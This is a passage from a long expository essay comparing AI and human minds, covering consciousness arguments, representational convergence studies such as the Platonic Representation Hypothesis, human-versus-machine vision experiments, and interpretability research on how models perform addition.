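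These arguments undercut evidence for consciousness in such systems without providing evidence against it. Schwitzgebel says this about his own argument, which he limits to mimics. It does not cover AlphaGo, because AlphaGo's training rewarded wins rather than resemblance to a Go player. He expects the argument to apply less to language models as their training depends more on success at real tasks, but he thinks it still applies to current ones because their human-sounding output comes mainly from pre-training.

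Silence, or talk that sounds nothing like ours, would also be weak evidence that a system has no mind. Octopuses say nothing, and a developer could train a model to deny having feelings whether or not it had any. Schwitzgebel notes that a strict enough Turing test would expose any machine built differently from us, and that it would be ridiculous to hold a visiting alien to that standard. An AI system's experience, if it had any, might come in brief bursts with no sense of time, or belong to no single subject because the system is spread over many servers. Such a system might have little to report that fits our vocabulary. Birch likewise thinks that AI could develop a profoundly alien kind of consciousness that our present theories are too immature to identify.

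The alternative is to look for the right internal organisation. Schwitzgebel considers global workspace theory probably the leading scientific account of consciousness. Under this theory, a thought is conscious when it becomes available to many specialised processes at once, such as speech, memory and planning. In 2017 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues argued that a few changes along these lines could make a self-driving car conscious. But the evidence for the theory comes from humans and other vertebrates. Schwitzgebel points out that even if the theory is true of all vertebrates, we would be guessing if we extended it to a machine.

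## Do machines and people represent the world alike?

Researchers who apply global workspace theory judge a machine by its internal organisation, so they need a way to compare the insides of different systems. Testing whether general intelligence needs human ways of thinking requires the same kind of comparison. The usual method is to find out which things each system treats as similar.

### Comparing two representations

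A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Researchers can compare two networks by looking at which inputs each one places close together and which it places far apart. They can't compare the positions directly, because the lists may differ in length and the tenth number in one may be unrelated to the tenth in the other.

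One measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, does this by counting. For each item i, it takes the k items nearest to i in network A and the k nearest in network B, and divides the number that appear in both sets by k. The score is the average over all items:

score = average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose an image network arranges five things mainly by colour, a text network arranges them mainly by kind, and k is 2.

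| Item | Nearest two, image network | Nearest two, text network | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | canary, banana | banana, canary | 2/2 |
| banana | canary, lemon | lemon, canary | 2/2 |
| canary | lemon, banana | crow, banana | 1/2 |
| crow | coal, banana | canary, coal | 1/2 |
| coal | crow, banana | crow, canary | 1/2 |

The overlaps add up to 3.5, so the score is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. A score of 1 would mean that every item had the same neighbours in both networks. The measure ignores order and distance, so the lemon counts as a perfect match even though its closest neighbour is the canary in one network and the banana in the other.

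Centred kernel alignment also uses the amounts of similarity. For each network, it builds a table of how similar every item is to every other item, subtracts the averages, and then measures how closely the two tables match. The score is 1 if one network's arrangement of the items is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's. The broadest differences among the items affect the score most.

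### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of input, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks increasingly recover the reality that produces them.

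Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and measured neighbour overlap. The better a language model was at predicting text, the greater its overlap with the vision models, including those trained on images alone.

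They gave three reasons to expect convergence:

- Every additional task rules out some representations, so few remain that serve many tasks.
- If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it.
- Training favours simple solutions, and more strongly in larger networks, which keeps them from settling on needlessly complicated ones.

They also worked out an idealised case. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

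log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and exactly one description, this quantity would be the same for pictures and for words, and both networks would end up with the same similarities. Colours come fairly close to this ideal. Arrangements of colours learned from which colours appear together in images, and from which colour words appear together in text, roughly match each other and the way people perceive colours.

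If the hypothesis is true, the space of possible minds matters less than it seems to, because generally capable systems would end up in the same small part of it. Humans would be there too, as long as their brains also model reality well. But pictures and descriptions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that no sentence fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also admit that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make AI systems converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The agreement they measured between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they did not know whether to call that strong or weak.

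### Agreement by chance

A score like 0.16 means little without knowing what unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calculates that the neighbour overlap expected by chance among n items is k/(n − 1). In the five-item example this is 2/4, so a score of 0.7 is less impressive than it looks. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and a k of 10, for which chance gives about 0.01, so their 0.16 is well above chance but still far from 1.

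The kernel alignment score expected by chance grows roughly with d/n, where d is the network's width, or how many numbers it uses to represent each item, and n is the number of items. In the comparisons between vision and language models, this ratio ran from 0.19 to 8. Wider networks therefore score as more alike even if they have nothing in common, and stronger networks are usually wider. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average.

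The correction Gröger and colleagues propose is to shuffle the data. They keep the pictures in order, assign the captions to pictures at random, and compute the score again, many times over. Shuffling destroys any real relationship but leaves the widths and the number of items as they were. They then find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

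corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14 after correction. When the reported score comes from the best match among many layers, the correction shuffles all the layers in the same way and picks the best match again, to account for that selection.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Kernel alignment initially rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic rise with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. In a further test, the models increasingly matched on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on shared local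 neighbourhoods. This hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, which implies it.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust raw kernel alignment. Untrained language models with random connections scored 0.864 against one another, while trained ones scored 0.612. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the networks' common design, and the similarity that remains after training to both that design and the statistics of their shared data.

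### Neighbours, categories and distances

A later paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), disputes what the surviving agreement consists of. It points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while kernel alignment is global and uses them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, this measure finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one tree, then counts how many links two networks share. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and agreement generally rose with model size.

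You and colleagues then gave full credit only for shared neighbours or links of similar length. A moderately strict version of this rule left 39% of the neighbour agreement and 35% of the link agreement, and a stricter one left less than 6% of each. Some fall was inevitable, but it is more telling that the larger models stood out less from the smaller ones as the rule became stricter. The representations therefore seem to converge in their pattern of relations, both local and global, but not in the distances.

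In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have another vehicle as its neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million and still compared only the 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, was still between 0.35 and 0.62. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. Both kinds of model apparently sort the world into similar broad categories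 but arrange the contents of each category differently.

Vague captions explain only part of the difference. Longer descriptions increased the agreement, but it levelled off at about 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a species perceives it, for example through warmth (ticks) or echoes (bats).

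Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer agreed more with vision models as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a broad knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after these descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length. Scores on mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with agreement, so the trend may be limited to abilities that depend on knowing about the world. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and a k of 10, so their result supports the trend for coarse agreement but does not refute the main point of Koepke and colleagues.

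Having the same task doesn't guarantee convergence either. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. The predictors all had the same design but received their input from different vision models. Those with transformer-based vision models became more alike in most environments, but one with an older, convolutional model did not become more like them. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to architecture. But the predictor with the convolutional model also performed worst in four of the five environments, and the Platonic hypothesis predicts convergence only among capable networks.

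### What a representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that no similarity score could show that networks represent reality, because correlation doesn't determine what a representation is about. They rely on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that seeing a dog regularly causes a certain state in a system, and that seeing a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the system has then mistaken a horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the system has made no mistake. Two networks can share such a state and score as very similar, but the score doesn't determine whether the state represents "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light".

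On a common view, a state represents what it has the function of tracking. Older versions of this view derive functions from evolution, which has a strange consequence for Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. Swampman would behave just like the original, but his states would represent nothing because they have no history. Nicholas Shea's version allows functions to come from learning as well, so a trained network could qualify. Researchers would then have to find out how later parts of the network use a state. Wang and colleagues provided evidence of this kind when they strengthened a "toxic persona" feature and made a model malicious.

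This is a good objection to the claim that networks are discovering reality, but it doesn't undermine the measured similarity between them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes a similar position, defending the idea that different systems share a semantic structure but calling the Platonic interpretation of this "unmotivated".

### From machines to people

All of these scores compare machines with machines. Two networks could agree completely because they learned from similar data, yet both differ from people. That data comes largely from the internet, where photographs and captions record what people thought worth showing or mentioning. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is "expected from overlapping internet data".

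The same data could also make networks agree with people, since people produced it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that common structure in networks may ultimately come from structure in the data, and that studying networks trained on language may therefore teach us about ourselves. Agreement of this kind would be real, but it would not show that every capable mind must represent the world as we do. A better test would use capable networks trained on data that people had neither written nor selected.

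### The odd one out

Researchers often compare networks with people by showing three objects and asking which is least like the other two. The largest collection of answers, THINGS, contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. Because people often disagree, even an ideal model could match only about two thirds of the choices.

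In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the task to VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. For each of 20 million sets of three pictures, they found the two with the most similar activity in a late layer and counted the third as the network's choice. They then looked for a small number of dimensions that would predict the choices, and needed 68 for people and 70 for the network. Overall, the human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55.

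The network's dimensions differed from people's. Raters who did not know which were which classified most of the human dimensions as semantic, such as being food, and more of the network's as visual, such as being round or green, or as a mixture. The network's closest counterpart to the human "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. The network and people often picked the same odd one out using different dimensions. Four other networks also leaned towards visual properties, though one that had learned to match images with text did so less.

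Language models might be expected to do better, because human writing is full of semantic categories. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) gave the THINGS task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, which also takes images. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, they collected 4.7 million judgements and reduced them to 66 dimensions. Xinhua (2025) reported that these dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories of object, and that models that take images matched human choices better than text-only models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested Meta's LLaMA3-70B on the human choices and found that it also scored below the ceiling of about 68% set by people's disagreements.

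Some of the remaining differences may follow a pattern in which people match words by association and language models match them by type. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) used a version of the task that involves choosing the word most similar to a given word. For "cat", people sometimes chose "meow", while language models chose "rat". For "dryer", people chose "lint", while the models chose "dishwasher". These are a handful of examples, and the paper calls for larger tests.

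Developers can also train networks towards human judgements. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) first adjusted one vision model until it matched 61.7% of the human choices in THINGS. They then had this model judge a very large number of new sets of pictures and trained other vision models on its judgements. Before this training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed lizards near other animals.

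The models improved most on comparisons between very different categories. On a new set of human judgements of this kind, the original models matched people 36% to 57% of the time and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. Individual people matched one another only 62% of the time, but that figure isn't directly comparable, because the test compared the models with the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's. Two much larger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models did before retraining.

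The retraining also made the models more like one another. They converged because they had all become more like people, which is a different route from the one Huh and colleagues describe. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the retrained models were better at learning a category from a single labelled picture. They also coped better with unusual photographs. These results support Lake and colleagues' view that human ways of representing things make learning more efficient.

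### Models and brains

Similarity judgements are still behaviour, so other researchers compare networks with brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In most of them, people in a scanner read or listened to a story, and a language model processed the same words. Researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The correlation between the predicted and recorded activity is the model's "brain score".

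Several of these studies found higher scores for larger models. But a model with more internal numbers gives the formula more values to use, so width may inflate brain scores much as it inflates kernel alignment. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Merlin and Toneva, however, found that some of the match in the brain's language regions remained after accounting for information about individual words and for how well the model predicted the next one. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly a childhood's worth, predicted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. The enormous amounts of text used to train today's models therefore seem to add little to this likeness.

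A model can also get a high brain score while organising information differently from the brain, because the fitted weights can select and recombine whatever information is useful. For example, *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that ratings of meaning produced by language models explained the match between a speaker's brain activity and a listener's about as well as people's ratings did. But the dimensions of meaning that accounted for this match were organised differently in the two sets of ratings, and the paper suggests that the models miss some dimensions more closely tied to human experience.

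## Do machines see as people do?

A brain score shows what information a network contains, but not how the network uses that information to decide what is in a picture. To study this, researchers give people and networks the same pictures and compare their answers. Both are nearly always right about clear photographs, so researchers alter the pictures to produce disagreements and mistakes.

### Texture and shape

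In the 2010s the standard image classifier was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small learned filters across a picture and combines the results over many layers. Researchers usually trained CNNs on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They commonly assumed that successive layers detected edges, then parts such as wheels, then whole objects such as cars. If so, CNNs would recognise things mainly by shape, as people do.

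Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, classified it as an Indian elephant, while people saw a cat. The researchers made 1,280 such pictures, showed each to people for 0.3 seconds and asked them to choose among 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.1%. Three other CNNs ranged from 17% to 43%.

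The networks' reliance on texture came largely from their training pictures. A CNN that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning much about overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the right label. When they trained ResNet-50 on these pictures, it classified by shape 81% of the time. It also handled most kinds of distortion better, though not blur.

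Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three flaws in the original test. The borrowed textures also carried colours and pieces of outline. They filled the background as well as the object, so the networks had more texture than shape to use. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second criticism. Removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

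Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they disrupted overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. But it kept only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up small parts, while people kept 76%. The older CNNs seem to have depended mostly on the shapes of small parts. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept 62% on the 6-by-6 grid, so much of the difference from people came from how engineers trained these networks.

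Repainted pictures show which cue a system follows when cues conflict, while removing a cue shows how much the system depends on it. ResNet-50 could therefore follow texture in the first test and still perform fairly well without it in the second.

### Changes that people barely notice

In 2013 researchers found that they could change a network's answer by altering a picture so slightly that people would dismiss the change as noise. To make such an adversarial image, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen wrong answer. It then adjusts the pixels to raise that probability, while keeping every change below a set limit. The network may then confidently classify an elephant as a clock. The altered picture often fools other networks too, including ones trained on different data, which suggests that the mistake is not a random glitch in one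 network.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the small changes that fool image classifiers exploit patterns that really do help to predict what is in a picture. Suppose a network must sort pictures into two categories, and y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature f assigns a number to each picture x. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right category. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture. Many features are useful but not robust, and ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature.

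To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a training set until a network put it in a randomly chosen category, then gave it that category's label. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the set looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time on a set with ten categories, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% of the time on a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks trained normally scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

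The new network had learned to recognise real cats from pictures that looked nothing like cats. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. In a harder version, every picture from one category got the same wrong label, so the features a person could see consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

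This is good evidence that a machine can recognise objects by a method that people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier" than any other equally predictive feature. However, their explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes these images from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network rather than real patterns in the data.

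These changes may affect people too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that they biased people towards the network's wrong answer when people saw the pictures only briefly. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When its experiments controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

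Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, ran a more careful test. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People could look for as long as they liked before choosing which was more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Because the test used both questions, a general preference for the clearer picture couldn't explain the results. Even when no pixel changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time. A network not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time.

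The effect on people is reliable but tiny, since guessing would give 50%. This suggests that people pick up some of the same patterns as networks but give them far less weight.

### Comparing mistakes

Two systems can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency. It counts two observers as agreeing on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, and then corrects for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

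error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers are each right on 80% of pictures. By chance, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when the accuracies are equal, a score of 0.5 would be expected if one observer copied half of the other's responses and gave the rest independently.

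On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, pairs of people scored 0.33 on average. ResNet-50 scored 0.07 with people, as did CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The two networks scored 0.71 with each other, so they were much more like each other than like people.

Similar mistakes are needed to conclude that two systems use the same method, but they aren't enough, because different methods can fail on the same pictures. Error consistency also penalises differences in accuracy. If one observer is right 95% of the time and another 60%, they must disagree on at least 35% of pictures, so their score can't exceed about 0.15. A machine can therefore score as unlike people simply because it is more accurate. Klein and colleagues re-analysed results for 52 networks and found that the difference between people and machines held up. The overall ranking of the networks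 was also fairly stable, but many of the reported differences between individual networks were within the margin of error.

### Grading distortions by difficulty for people

Comparisons on distorted pictures are also difficult because nobody can say how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise, and some distortions leave nothing anyone could recognise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore graded distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. They used existing results in which people sorted pictures into 16 categories, with four people for each level of each distortion.

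They first converted each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out scores close to 100%. They then calculated

difficulty score = (mean with distortion − mean without distortion) / standard deviation without distortion

For undistorted pictures, the converted scores averaged about 2.14, which corresponds to 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cut people's accuracy to 50%, which converts to 0, would therefore score about −7.6, meaning about 7.6 standard deviations below that average.

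A statistical clustering method sorted the distortions into four grades. The "reference" grade includes undistorted pictures and a few very mild distortions. Distortions in the "near" grade make people moderately less accurate, those in the "far" grade make them much less accurate, and those in the "extreme" grade leave them no better than chance. Xu and colleagues left the extreme grade out of their comparison because people no longer agreed with one another about those pictures.

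The study covered 31 models from three families. The first was CNNs. The second was mostly vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other. The third was vision-language models, here versions of CLIP and BLIP, which learn from pictures paired with text but are not chat assistants. Each model's score was the average of its error consistency with people and how often it and a person gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, divided by the score that people achieved with one another.

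With near distortions, vision-language models and CNNs made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate. With far distortions, the mistakes of vision-language models and transformers were about equally human-like, and more so than those of CNNs. Under heavy blur or noise, the CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Vision-language models were therefore the most consistently human-like family, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other on average.

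Machine mistakes most resembled human ones in the choice of wrong answer under near distortions, where several models matched people's wrong answers almost as often as people matched one another's. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mild distortion can create a "false lead", which makes a picture look like the same wrong object to many observers. Those observers may still be using different cues. Texture and shape usually still indicate the same object in a mildly distorted picture, so a CNN and a person may agree even if one relies on texture and the other on shape. The CNNs' collapse under heavier distortion fits this explanation.

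The vision-language models may have done well because they learned human categories from language. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise found that guidance from language during training made vision models rely less on texture and more on shape. But CLIP and BLIP also learned from far more pictures than the CNNs, which trained only on ImageNet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of more data.

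### Newer vision-language models

Networks now match or exceed human accuracy on clear photographs, and some cope with certain kinds of noise better than people do. Chat models that accept images can describe a scene and answer questions about it, but they have made strange mistakes. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested leading models of the time on altered versions of familiar images. One was the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two circles of equal size look unequal because of what surrounds them. In the altered version, the circles really are unequal. The models averaged about 17% accuracy on such images, and telling them to rely only on details in the image raised this to 19%. They apparently answered from what they had learned about the familiar versions.

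In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) compared more recent open models with more than 54,000 people in November 2026. They combined pictures of different objects in seven ways and asked which of 16 labels best described the result. Some pictures took their coarse, blurry structure from one object and their fine detail from another, while others had the name of one object written across a photograph of another. The models nearly always recognised at least one of the objects, but they often chose different ones from those people chose.

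| Preference | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse structure over fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Pictured object over written word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Left picture over right picture | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |

The models also differed from one another, and sometimes from other sizes of the same model, but all of them shared a few human preferences, such as choosing an object in front over one partly hidden behind it. The human figures depend on viewing conditions, since people rely more on coarse structure when a picture is small or far away. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, so they might answer differently when given time to reason.

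Instructions changed some of these preferences far more than others. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked Gemma-4-12B for the written word, it chose the word 98.7% of the time, up from 6.6%. Asking for the coarse structure raised that choice only from 44.1% to 56.5%. The researchers then trained a few extra inputs to accompany each picture, leaving the models themselves unchanged. These inputs steered models towards either coarse structure or fine detail at least 87% of the time. The models could therefore use coarse structure, the cue that people prefer, even though they didn't favour it by default.

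## Do language models calculate and infer as people do?

The vision experiments compare people's answers and mistakes with those of networks, but reveal little about the steps behind them. Researchers can also compare the steps when the task is addition, because schools teach people an explicit procedure and researchers have traced much of what happens inside a network when it adds.

### Adding by turning a dial

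A person can add numbers by turning the hand of a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 8 and 7 means starting from 12 and turning the hand 240 degrees, then another 210. The total is 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, so the hand lands on 3. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a network that adds in this way. They trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised these pairs and did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of the others right too. It had learned to turn each number a into an angle, 360° × k × a / 113, where k sets how fast the dial turns. It then combined the angles using a rule from school trigonometry,

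cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and the matching rule for sines. Finally, it scored each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total turn. The score is 1 when there is no gap.

On a single slow dial, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the network added up the scores from five dials that turn at different speeds. On the clock, for 8 + 7, the ordinary dial gives 3 a score of 1 and 4 a score of 0.87. A faster dial that turns 150 degrees for each hour also gives 3 a score of 1, but it gives 4 a score of −0.87. The totals are 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did no better than chance when they removed the frequencies of its five dials, and slightly better than before when they removed all other frequencies instead.

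The network uses cosines to compute a function that people compute without them. It could have used another method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the dial with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths end to end. Other researchers found that some small networks learned a different circular method for the same task.

### How language models add 36 and 59

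Language models learn ordinary addition, in which sums don't start again at 12 or 113, from text that is mostly about other things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced which features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence which others when it adds 36 and 59. They found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

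Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers and estimates totals. But the researchers found nothing in the model like the method taught in school, which is to add the columns from right to left and carry.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works in texts that contain no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. The researchers confirmed this by replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, after which the model predicted 1998.

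When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the calculation in this conversation, they found the same features as before. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its method. People can also be wrong about why they did something. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers comparing identical stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. Still, a child who reports carrying the one is usually right, and may have written it above the next column.

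Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These added numbers below 100 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. The models represented each number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line, for the number's size, with dials that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, the dials would give:

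| Dial repeats every | 36 | 59 | Total turn | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last dial shows the whole answer, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the dial that repeats every 10, which makes the last digit easier to tell. Using the dials together resembles the way Claude combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

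To test whether the models used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the internal activity for that number with what the helix predicted for the right one. This restored the right answer almost as well as inserting the model's real activity. They could not find out exactly how a model combines two helices into one, and the evidence was weaker for Llama than for the others. They also warn that this may be only one of several methods a model uses. They compare the helix to the decimal digits people use, where the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and the last two repeat every 100. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models learn similar repeating patterns for numbers.

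Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Many people would solve the problem in much the same way. When the researchers transferred the relevant activity from this question to an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. It used the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Language models also represent the months in a circle, so the result is a reason for caution about the comparisons of representations described earlier, because a network may represent things in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

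### Carrying in longer sums

Longer sums are harder for a language model partly because it writes the answer from left to right, so it has to write the first digit before the digits that might carry into it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models deal with this by looking only one digit ahead. This works fairly well when adding two numbers but fails with more than two.

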